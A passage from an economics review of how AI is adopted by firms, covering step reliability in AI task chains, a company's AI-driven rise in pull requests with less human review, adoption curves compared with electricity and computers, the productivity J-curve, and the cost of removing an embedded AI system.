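The same multiplication makes long chains very sensitive to the reliability of each step. Suppose a chain has 20 independent steps and a person needs half an hour to request and check each attempt.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed | Expected human time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 84 minutes |
| 96% | 44% | 68 minutes |
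| 97% | 54% | 55 minutes |
| 99% | 82% | 37 minutes |
| 99.9% | 98% | 31 minutes |

Suppose a person can do all 20 steps by hand in an hour, at three minutes each, and checking the AI's work takes half an hour however many steps it did. Handing over the whole chain is too slow if the AI is 96% reliable at each step, but worthwhile at 97%. Handing over only some of the steps is never the fastest option, so the firm goes from using AI for no steps to using it for all 20 when reliability passes about 96.6%. Someone who counted the tasks AI performed in this firm would see no progress for a long time, then a sudden jump.

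Demirer, Horton and colleagues give an example in which a skilled step that is hard for AI comes before a simple one. They measure AI quality as the chance of success on a task of standard difficulty. As quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77, the firm uses AI only for the simple step, and its costs fall gradually from 18 to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the cheapest option is for AI to do both steps in sequence and for one less-skilled worker to check the result. By 0.85, the cost has halved to about 6.2.

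The example assumes the less-skilled worker can judge a result that depends on skilled work, which is more plausible for code than for a contract. The model also assumes the final check catches every failure. Suppose the reviewer of the 20-step chain catches only 80% of failed attempts and accepts all the good ones. About 26% of the accepted work is then faulty at 95% reliability per step, and about 4% at 99%. A firm with weaker reviewers should therefore wait for more reliable AI before adopting long chains.

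The steps of real work are rarely independent either. An agent may notice and correct an early mistake, which makes the chain more reliable than the product of its steps' success rates. A firm can also add a short check partway through. In the 20-step example at 95% reliability, a five-minute check after step ten cuts the expected time from 84 minutes to about 58, just below the hour the work takes by hand. Automated tests give software developers many such checks, which may partly explain why coding has changed sooner than other office work.

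### Augmentation, automation and reconstruction

A firm that adopts a chain has begun to reorganise its work. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) divides this change into three stages, which can overlap within one firm.

| Stage | What changes | Example in shopping | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | AI helps with single tasks, and people control the order of work | AI summarises product reviews | Widespread, and the main way people use AI |
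| Automation | People delegate routine tasks but keep the old workflow | An agent reorders groceries | Early examples |
| Reconstruction | Firms redesign the workflow around AI | Buyers' and sellers' agents negotiate directly | Some elements in coding, otherwise conjecture |

The researchers, all at Microsoft Research, offer the stages as a perspective and present no new data. They expect the largest gains from reconstruction, much as electric motors brought the largest gains after owners redesigned their factories. In coding, some developers already spend more of their time defining problems and editing what agents produce. For shopping, education and news, the researchers describe only what reconstruction could look like.

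They name four obstacles to reconstruction, and buying a better model does not remove any of them. Firms lack ways to inspect what agents did and to assign responsibility for failures. Much company data is unsuitable for agents to use reliably. Most business software is designed for a person to read the screens and fill in the forms. Finally, established firms can pay for a redesign but have little incentive to disrupt a profitable business, while newcomers have the incentive but less money.

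Rothschild and colleagues expect automation within old workflows to be temporary, because they think a competitor with a redesigned workflow will eventually force other firms to follow. They do not show that this has happened outside coding. Li and colleagues, however, expect partial automation to last in many tasks because near-perfect accuracy is so expensive. Both could be right, since a firm may redesign its whole workflow and still have people complete the part of each task that is too expensive to automate.

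### A company that tried to double its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within 12 months. The officer measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The researchers obtained the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

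Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of the rise could have come from other changes at the company, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate of the gain is 1.46 times. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest grew with use.

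The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, and productive developers may simply use it more. Two alternative methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that developers did not just split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

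The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

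The company thus kept up mainly by having software review the code as well. It reorganised its work partly because its reviewers could not cope with the volume, which is a weaker reason for loosening supervision than evidence that the code had become safer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure could miss defects that take longer to surface or code that has become harder to maintain. People who read less of the code may also find fewer changes to reverse.

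This company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on coding tools, so other firms may gain less. Public projects show a less consistent decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused much of it.

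### From written code to software people use

After a pull request is merged, it takes more work to turn the code into a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's effect remains at later stages of production. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Because the comparison group came from the previous year, its members were less likely to be using AI too.

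The researchers examined three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The table gives their estimates of output after a developer has adopted all three, relative to output before.

| Stage of production | Output relative to before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
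| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, while releases rose by 30%. The 180% is the sum of separate estimates for the three generations, based on partly different groups of developers. The 30% leaves out any contribution from agents that work alone, since they cannot publish releases themselves, and is based on the minority of developers who had published releases before.

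Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers studied developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if timing explained all of that rise, most of the AI effect on commits would remain. The AI effect on releases is small enough that timing matters more.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute the decline from stage to stage to the human effort each stage still requires, such as reviewing and combining changes and then preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of earlier stages and this human effort, which means that code is a poor substitute for it. At an elasticity of zero, more code would be useless without more human effort, while above one, enough code could make up for a shortage of effort.

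In their model, such a low elasticity limits the gain even if AI produces unlimited code. With human effort fixed, output at the next stage can grow by a factor of at most

(1 − *θ*)^(−1/3),

where *θ* is the percentage by which that output initially rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If *θ* is 0.5, unlimited code raises output at the next stage by at most 26%. To gain more, a firm has to add people at that stage or give AI some of their work, as the company with the doubling target did with its reviews.

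The two studies differ on why the gains grow over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose with each developer's accumulated use of AI, though the researchers could not separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute more of the growth to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, while early users of an autocomplete tool whose model did not change showed no such rise. Firms that start late can catch up quickly if better models are the main cause, but will trail early adopters for longer if practice matters more.

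Both studies support the idea that faster coding moves the bottleneck to later work, but they measure some parts of this shift better than others. The company's records show directly that reviewers had more to do. Neither study separately measures testing, one of several things that could delay a release.

Demand can become a bottleneck too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in all but SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new applications in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience. The new applications may be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and these data are not enough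 to tell which. The data also exclude software that firms write for their own staff, which can be valuable with only a handful of users.

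## How fast AI spreads through an economy, compared with electricity and computers

The software company with the doubling target and the developers on GitHub adopted AI early and used it heavily, but most firms do not use it yet. The effect on the whole economy depends on how soon those firms start and how much of their work they change. Economists have mostly studied this question through older technologies, especially electricity and the computer, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably.

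### The S-shaped adoption curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as fewer potential users remain. On a graph, the share of adopters over time looks like a stretched S. The most common formula for it is the logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *A*(*t*) is adoption at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that adoption approaches, *r* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

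One explanation for the shape is imitation. Firms learn about a technology from those that already have it, so growth depends both on the number of adopters and on the number of firms still left to persuade:

d*A*/d*t* = *r* × *A* × (1 − *A*/*K*).

An S-shaped adoption curve can also arise without firms imitating each other, so the shape alone isn't enough to tell why firms adopt. If the price of a technology falls steadily and each firm buys once the benefit exceeds the price, the few firms with the most to gain buy first, the many with moderate gains follow, and the few with the least to gain buy last.

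Rearranging the formula gives ln(*A*/(*K* − *A*)) = *r*(*t* − *t*₀), so two readings and an assumed ceiling are enough to fit a curve. The readings come from the US Census Bureau, which asks firms with employees every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied, gives the share as 17.3% for the two weeks ending 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks ending 4 October 2026, about 0.88 years later.

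Suppose every firm will eventually use AI, so that *K* is 100%. The number of adopters per non-adopter then rose from 0.209 (17.3/82.7) to 0.326 (24.6/75.4). The logarithm of this ratio grew by 0.444, which makes *r* about 0.50 a year. Other ceilings give other curves through the same two points:

| Assumed ceiling | Speed *r* per year | Share in late April 2026 on this curve | Time from October 2026 to 30% | Time to 50% |
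|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 20.7% | 0.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 60% | 0.61 | 20.8% | 0.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 35% | 1.00 | 21.1% | 0.9 years | Never |

In late April the three curves lie within half a percentage point of one another. The survey is noisier than that, since the reported share fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two successive fortnights in January and February. The data are therefore about equally consistent with a future in which every firm uses AI and one in which two-thirds never do. Another year of data would not clearly distinguish the two, because the curve that levels off at 100% of firms reaches 35% in October 2027, while the curve that levels off at 35% reaches 30%.

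The forecasts are also sensitive to small amounts of new data. When fitted in late July, with the share at 21.8%, the curve with a 100% ceiling predicted that half of all firms would use AI by August 2029. Adding ten more weeks of data brings that date forward to December 2028. With a 60% ceiling, the same ten weeks move the date by almost a year.

The ceiling on adoption can also rise, because a better or cheaper model can give firms a reason to adopt AI when they had none before. Some owners who answer "no" may already be using AI in their accounting software without noticing.

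### How early readings mislead

In November 2025 the same survey seemed to show that adoption had stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the share of Americans using AI at work, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". But adoption had risen over a longer period. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, calculated that the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025.

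Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions". Willison (2026) shows in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% answered yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of that increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate how fast adoption grew. Under the new question alone, the share of these large firms answering yes rose from about 30% in February to about 41% by October.

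The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that people formerly called this AI. The first two readings after the change were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term has caused no obvious break, but it could hide a small change in AI use or create the appearance of one.

Firms' plans have become a fair guide to their AI use over the next few months. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compared the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months with the share that did. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, and it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were. These plans cannot show how many firms will eventually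 use AI, because a firm that will adopt it in 2031 has no plan to report yet.

### Why surveys disagree

Estimates of AI adoption for roughly the same period range from under a fifth to over two-thirds, mainly because researchers count different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Census Bureau's figures both by firm and by employment. One of Allen's sources is a survey that asks individuals whether they use generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) excludes firms with fewer than ten employees from its figures, which appear in IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026).

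| What the survey counts | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms with employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| US individuals, for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Firms in OECD countries with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Firms of executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published February 2026 | 69% |

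Weighting adoption rates by employment matters because most firms are small. If an economy has nine firms with ten employees each and one firm with 910, and only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 10% by firm and 91% by employment. But the 91% includes everyone whose employer uses AI somewhere, and many of them may never use it themselves. People can also use a chatbot without their employer knowing, which is one reason why 41% of people may use AI for work while only 18% of firms report any use.

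Estimates of AI use also draw on different samples of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are not a random sample of American firms. The Census Bureau tries to represent every employer, but only about 10% of the firms it approached answered its detailed questions on AI, and those firms may differ from the rest.

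National averages also combine very different industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the AI use rate in May at about 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail. Adoption may level off at a different point in each industry, in which case a single national curve is a convenient summary rather than a pattern that adoption must follow.

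### Spread between places

A technology can reach half the firms in a country while whole regions go without. Anthropic has measured this for Claude with an index that compares a US state's share of Claude usage with its share of the working-age population. A state with an index of 2 uses Claude twice as much as its population would suggest. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic modelled how the index, *U*, moves towards 1:

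ln *U*(next quarter) = *β* × ln *U*(this quarter).

From August to November 2025, the gap in usage between states (on a logarithmic scale) shrank to about 0.77 of its earlier size, a ratio called *β*. At that rate, the gap would halve roughly every eight months. The important technologies of the twentieth century took around half a century to spread across the country, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.99, or halving the gap every 17 years. Anthropic estimated that states would reach equal usage in two to five years.

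By March, Anthropic had three more months of data and lengthened the estimate to five to nine years. That is still several times faster than the older technologies, but the revision shows that a single quarter of data is weak evidence. Random noise can also look like convergence, because a state with an unusually high reading in one quarter will probably have a lower one in the next.

Claude use has not converged across countries. The 20 countries that use Claude most for their population accounted for 45% of per-person usage in November and 48% in February. National income explains much of the difference between countries, and early users in poorer countries tend to be technical specialists or students. Within rich countries, use of AI also differs by age. The OECD found that 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, and that 43% of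 the older group saw no need for it.

### Use and depth of use

ChatGPT is the most familiar evidence that AI spreads quickly. According to a table of OpenAI's announcements in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), it had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 250 million in October 2024, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide, by the autumn of 2026. The number more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and grew by half the following year. ChatGPT may have reached the upper bend of an S-shaped adoption curve, but that curve would describe only one product, since people who use a competitor also count as adopters of AI.

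Weekly user counts include both people who use ChatGPT once a week and people who work with it all day, so payment is a slightly better sign of serious use. In February 2026, OpenAI had over 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users. By December the combined figure exceeded 100 million, a rise of about 70%, while weekly users grew by about a third. Such series need careful reading because, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI was still reporting monthly users in June and now reports weekly ones.

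Firms that use AI mostly use it for a few things. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of them used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to replace any. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Small firms, too, often use AI without relying on it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,473 business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme, and so were probably keener than most. Of those who used AI, 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

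Agents have spread furthest in large companies. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey for the consultancy McKinsey, report that 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing. About 36% of respondents worked for the large organisations, so roughly 28% of all respondents must have been scaling agents somewhere, most of them evidently in only one or two functions.

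In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents reported that AI had some effect on earnings before interest and taxes. That share was no higher than the year before, even though more large companies were using AI agents. Respondents can report an effect without having measured it, so even that figure is uncertain.

Anthropic's two reports examine depth by measuring how concentrated Claude's use is in a few tasks. In November 2025 the ten most common work tasks made up 24% of conversations in the Claude app, and fixing software errors alone made up 6%. By February 2026 the top ten had fallen to 19%. Part of the fall came from people using Claude for a wider range of tasks, but coding was also moving from the app to tools that use Claude through its API, students in some countries were on holiday, and new users were asking more about sport and home maintenance. Among API customers, who are mostly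 businesses, use became more concentrated, with the top ten tasks rising from 28% in August 2025 to 32% in November and 33% in February.

Anthropic also reports that for about half of all jobs, Claude has performed at least a quarter of the tasks. A task counts if anyone in the samples used Claude for it, so the figure does not mean that half of all workers hand over a quarter of their work.

### The electric motor in American factories

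In 1990 the economic historian Paul David published "The Dynamo and the Computer", still the standard source for comparing a new technology with electricity. He was responding to Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

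Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, in London and New York, in 1882. Seventeen years later, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electric motors took about two more decades to reach half of factory power. By 1929 their share was 78%, according to Warren Devine's "From Shafts to Wires" (1983).

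Much of the delay came from factories having been designed around steam power. A large steam engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners built factories several floors high to keep the shafts short. They placed machines where the shaft could drive them rather than where the work would flow best. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was in use, and a broken belt could stop an entire room.

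The first factory owners to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a lightly built single-storey building with room for cranes and windows in the roof. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, rearrange them later, and stop one without stopping the rest.

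An owner whose steam-driven factory still worked had little reason to tear it down for these benefits. David attributed much of the slow adoption before the 1920s to this reluctance, the price of electricity, which had to fall first, and the time engineers and architects needed to learn the new designs. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and he linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

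The logistic curve describes this history well. A curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 has a growth rate *r* of about 0.15 a year. It predicts 81% for 1929, close to Devine's figure, but nobody in 1899 could have known the ceiling or *r*. Computers entered American homes at almost the same speed. The Census Bureau found that 8% of households had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one in 2000.

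| Technology | What the share measures | Speed *r* per year, with a ceiling of 100% | Time from 5% to 50% at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Mechanical power in US factories | 0.15 | 20 years |
| Home computers | US households that own one | 0.15 | 19 years |
| AI | US firms that use it at all | 0.50 | 6 years |

On these numbers AI is spreading more than three times as fast. But the first row measures depth of use, so a factory that installed one motor added almost nothing to it, while the last row counts any firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks. The closest measure of depth for AI is time spent using it. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. By that measure, AI was about where the electric motor was in 1899. The comparison is rough, because executives are not typical workers and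 hours spent using AI leave out the work agents do unattended.

### General-purpose technologies

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper "General Purpose Technologies" gave economists a common name for steam, electricity and computers. These technologies are used in most sectors, keep improving, and make further inventions worthwhile in the sectors that use them. The third property matters most for speed because those inventions take time. The electric motor, for example, raised productivity through the single-storey factory, which people first had to invent.

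This creates a coordination problem. Suppose a company could build a good system for scheduling hospital staff, but only if AI models become more reliable. The model developer would gain from the extra reliability only if companies like this one became customers. Each side has to invest before it knows what the other will do, and each keeps only part of the total benefit, because hospitals and patients get the rest. Both therefore invest less, and later, than would be best overall. If hospitals pay for a more reliable model, other users, such as law firms, also benefit.

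Large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing for AI without waiting for proof of demand, so this half of the problem looks mild at present. The other half is inventing new ways to work in thousands of separate industries, which has no comparable source of money.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, predicts how this delay will show up in productivity statistics. When a firm redesigns its work around a new technology, it uses people and money to create lasting assets, such as new procedures and trained staff. Accountants and statisticians count the people and money but mostly leave out the assets, so measured productivity at first falls below its true level. Later, the firm profits from these unrecorded assets, and measured productivity grows faster than true productivity.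 On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, it has some of them redesign the work instead.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Counted output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
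| 3 | 100 | 0 | 125 | 125 |

Official figures would show productivity falling by 20% over two years and then jumping by 56% in one, when it had actually stayed flat and then risen by 25%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson corrected the American figures for this kind of unrecorded investment related to computers and software, and estimated that the level of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official one.

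The example also shows the theory's weakness as a guide to AI. If the redesign had failed and output in year 3 had returned to 100, the figures for the first two years would have been the same. Low measured productivity fits both a J-curve and a technology that never raises productivity, so an optimist can explain away disappointing numbers for a long time. With computers, American productivity growth did eventually pick up in the mid-1990s, and Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel (2000) attributed about two-thirds of the increase to information technology. But the recoveries of two famous technologies, electricity and computers, are little evidence of how many others started slowly and never recovered.

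*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Mu-Jeung Yang and colleagues, is the most direct test of the J-curve for AI so far. It uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Plants that adopted AI lost productivity and profit in the short run, which matches the initial dip in the J-curve, and older businesses lost the most. About a third of the loss in older plants came from abandoning structured management practices. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived grew more strongly later. The evidence for this later rise is weaker, because a sample of survivors leaves out the firms for which the investment never paid off. The AI in these plants also predates today's general models, and a chatbot subscription disrupts a business much less than new machinery does.

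There is only limited evidence on whether more recent AI follows the J-curve. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. This pattern fits the J-curve, but people also predict later gains from most new investments, and less than half a percent a year would be a small upturn. The studies of developers found that output rose at the first stage of production without an initial dip, which suggests that the delay may come more from turning completed tasks into products than from the tasks themselves.

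### The dispute over speed

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and computers did. They distinguish between progress in methods, the development of products, and adoption, which they say can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions can change. They think adoption is most limited where mistakes are dangerous. They accept that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers, but reply that a chatbot costs far less than a computer did. They cite estimates from 2024 that people used generative AI in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

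Their opponents think sufficiently capable AI breaks the pattern. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out both positions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction. On the faster view, which the review associates with Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tom Davidson, a highly capable system could adapt to an organisation as a new colleague does, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up its own deployment. Companies and countries that waited would lose ground to their competitors. Each cognitive task that AI takes over would help to automate the next.

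A small calculation shows where the two sides part. Let *f* be the fraction of an installation that AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The whole installation then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a firm needs two years to put an AI system to full use, with half the time spent on technical work such as connecting databases and half on approvals, training and agreeing who does what. If AI does the technical half ten times as fast, the project still takes 13 months. If AI does that half instantly, the project takes 12. But if AI could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project would take less than five months. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect hold that the share of the work AI can speed up is modest and that better models will not raise it much. Aschenbrenner expects that share to approach 100%.

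Sarma and colleagues consider the current evidence mixed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Better models have since replaced those used in the trial, but the result is still a reason for caution about surveys such as McKinsey's, in which people report effects they may have misjudged.

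More data of this sort may not settle the matter. The RAND review points out that the absence of large effects is consistent with both slow integration and the early part of a J-curve. Those who expect AI to spread faster can also argue that measurements of today's systems don't apply to systems that can remove obstacles to their own adoption. Sarma and colleagues conclude that an answer may require either observing far more capable systems as they encounter those obstacles or a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome organisational and regulatory friction.

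That may be too pessimistic about what people can learn in the meantime. Firms could record how long each part of an AI project takes with each generation of models. If the technical part gets shorter but the total barely changes, *f* is small in that industry. If approvals and training also get shorter, because an agent prepares the documents and teaches the staff, that would be evidence for the faster view before anyone builds the systems it describes. The records still wouldn't show what happens when new companies organise around AI from the start and have no existing operations to convert.

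### Where the comparison with electricity fails

Electricity could not spread until power stations and wires were built. AI reaches its users over networks, computers and accounts that they already have, which is why ChatGPT could gain a million users in five days. When OpenAI switched dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, thousands of offices received an agent without any new wiring. Computing power can still run short, as it did for dots in September, but the missing capacity is in a few data centres rather than across a whole country.

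AI improves much faster than the electric motor did. A factory owner who installed a motor in 1905 could plan around it for twenty years, but a firm that designs its work around an AI model's weaknesses may find within months that the next model does not have them. Rapid improvement can speed up adoption by removing old objections, but it also gives cautious firms a reason to wait, since what they build this year may soon be unnecessary.

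An AI agent can help a company adapt to using it, which an electric motor could not do. The agent can write the software that connects it to the company's records, test the connection and draft instructions for the staff. It cannot yet do all of this unaided in an ordinary firm, but even partial help reduces the cost of adaptation that kept computer vision out of the small bakery.

Other differences slow the spread of AI. One unit of electricity is the same as any other, and a factory owner did not have to check whether a motor had turned correctly. A contract drafted by AI may be excellent or subtly wrong, so the buyer has to pay for checking as well as for the product. The buyer also cannot always leave responsibility for mistakes with the supplier. Courts, insurers and professional bodies decide who is responsible, and better models do not make them decide faster.

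Reorganisation may be the closest match between the two cases. Firms today have old software, job descriptions and approval chains designed around people, and these still work, as the iron shafts under factory ceilings did when electricity arrived. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI raised output much more in recent software projects than in older ones. A manager can change a reporting line faster than a factory owner could replace a building, but the people it affects still have to agree to the change and learn to work with it.

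## Why an embedded AI system becomes hard to remove

A factory owner who had put up a light single-storey building for electric motors could not go back to steam without adding shafts, belts and a roof strong enough to carry them. A firm that reorganises its work around an AI system gets into a similar position, and the cost of leaving can grow even if the system itself does not change. That cost is roughly

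*F* + *T* × (*v* − *s*),

where *F* is the one-off cost of changing over, *T* is the number of days until the replacement works as well, *v* is what the AI system is worth per day, and *s* is what the best available alternative is worth per day in the meantime.

Suppose a system that processes invoices is worth $1,000 a day. In its first months, the firm's accountants still know the old routine and could provide $800 of that value by hand. If the changeover takes 30 days and costs $5,000, plus the $200 of value lost each day, removing the system costs $11,000. Three years later, the system has the same authority, but some accountants have left and the rest are out of practice and could provide only $300 a day. If the changeover now takes 120 days and costs $20,000 plus the lost value, removing the system costs $104,000.

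### Rebuilt workflows and provider-specific software

Rebuilding work around AI mainly raises *F*. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes this process in software engineering. Requirements, tests and logs used to help people understand and check a program. When an agent does the work, it follows the requirements, uses the test results to decide what to do next, and draws on the logs in later decisions. A team that removes the agent still has all these files, but it has to find people to do the agent's steps and give them instructions they can follow.

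The team also keeps the code the agent wrote. At the company that set out to double its output, nearly a third of pull requests in April 2026 had no human review. If that company lost its AI tools, it would write less new code, but its engineers would still have to maintain code that no human had reviewed.

A firm can also replace one AI provider with another, which is usually easier than going back to manual work. It then has to adapt what it built for the first provider, such as prompts, connections to company data, permission settings and tests. In an NDTV article, Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, recommends that firms put a layer of software between their own systems and the AI model so that they can redirect requests to another provider. This lowers *F*, but it cannot make the second model behave like the first. A prompt that works reliably with one model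 may not work with another, so the firm still needs to test the replacement on its own cases.

Rapid progress in AI can discourage a firm from switching providers. If a rival's model would save the firm $100,000 a year and switching costs $60,000, the rival has to keep its lead for more than seven months to make the switch worthwhile. Developers now release new models so often that the firm can't count on a lead lasting that long. It may therefore reasonably stay with a provider that is almost always slightly worse. However, AI agents can rewrite much of the connecting software, which makes switching cheaper than it was for older business systems.

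### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because users share knowledge, suppliers build add-ons and large-scale production lowers the price. In "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can lead everyone to adopt the same technology, largely by chance.

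In a simple version of his model, firms choose one after another between technologies A and B. If *m* firms have already chosen A and *n* have chosen B, the next firm gets

*a* + *rm* from A, or *b* + *rn* from B.

Here *a* and *b* are what each technology is worth to the firm by itself, and *r* is the value each earlier adopter adds. Half of the firms naturally prefer A, and the other half prefer B by the same margin. A firm that prefers A will still choose B if

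*n* − *m* > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

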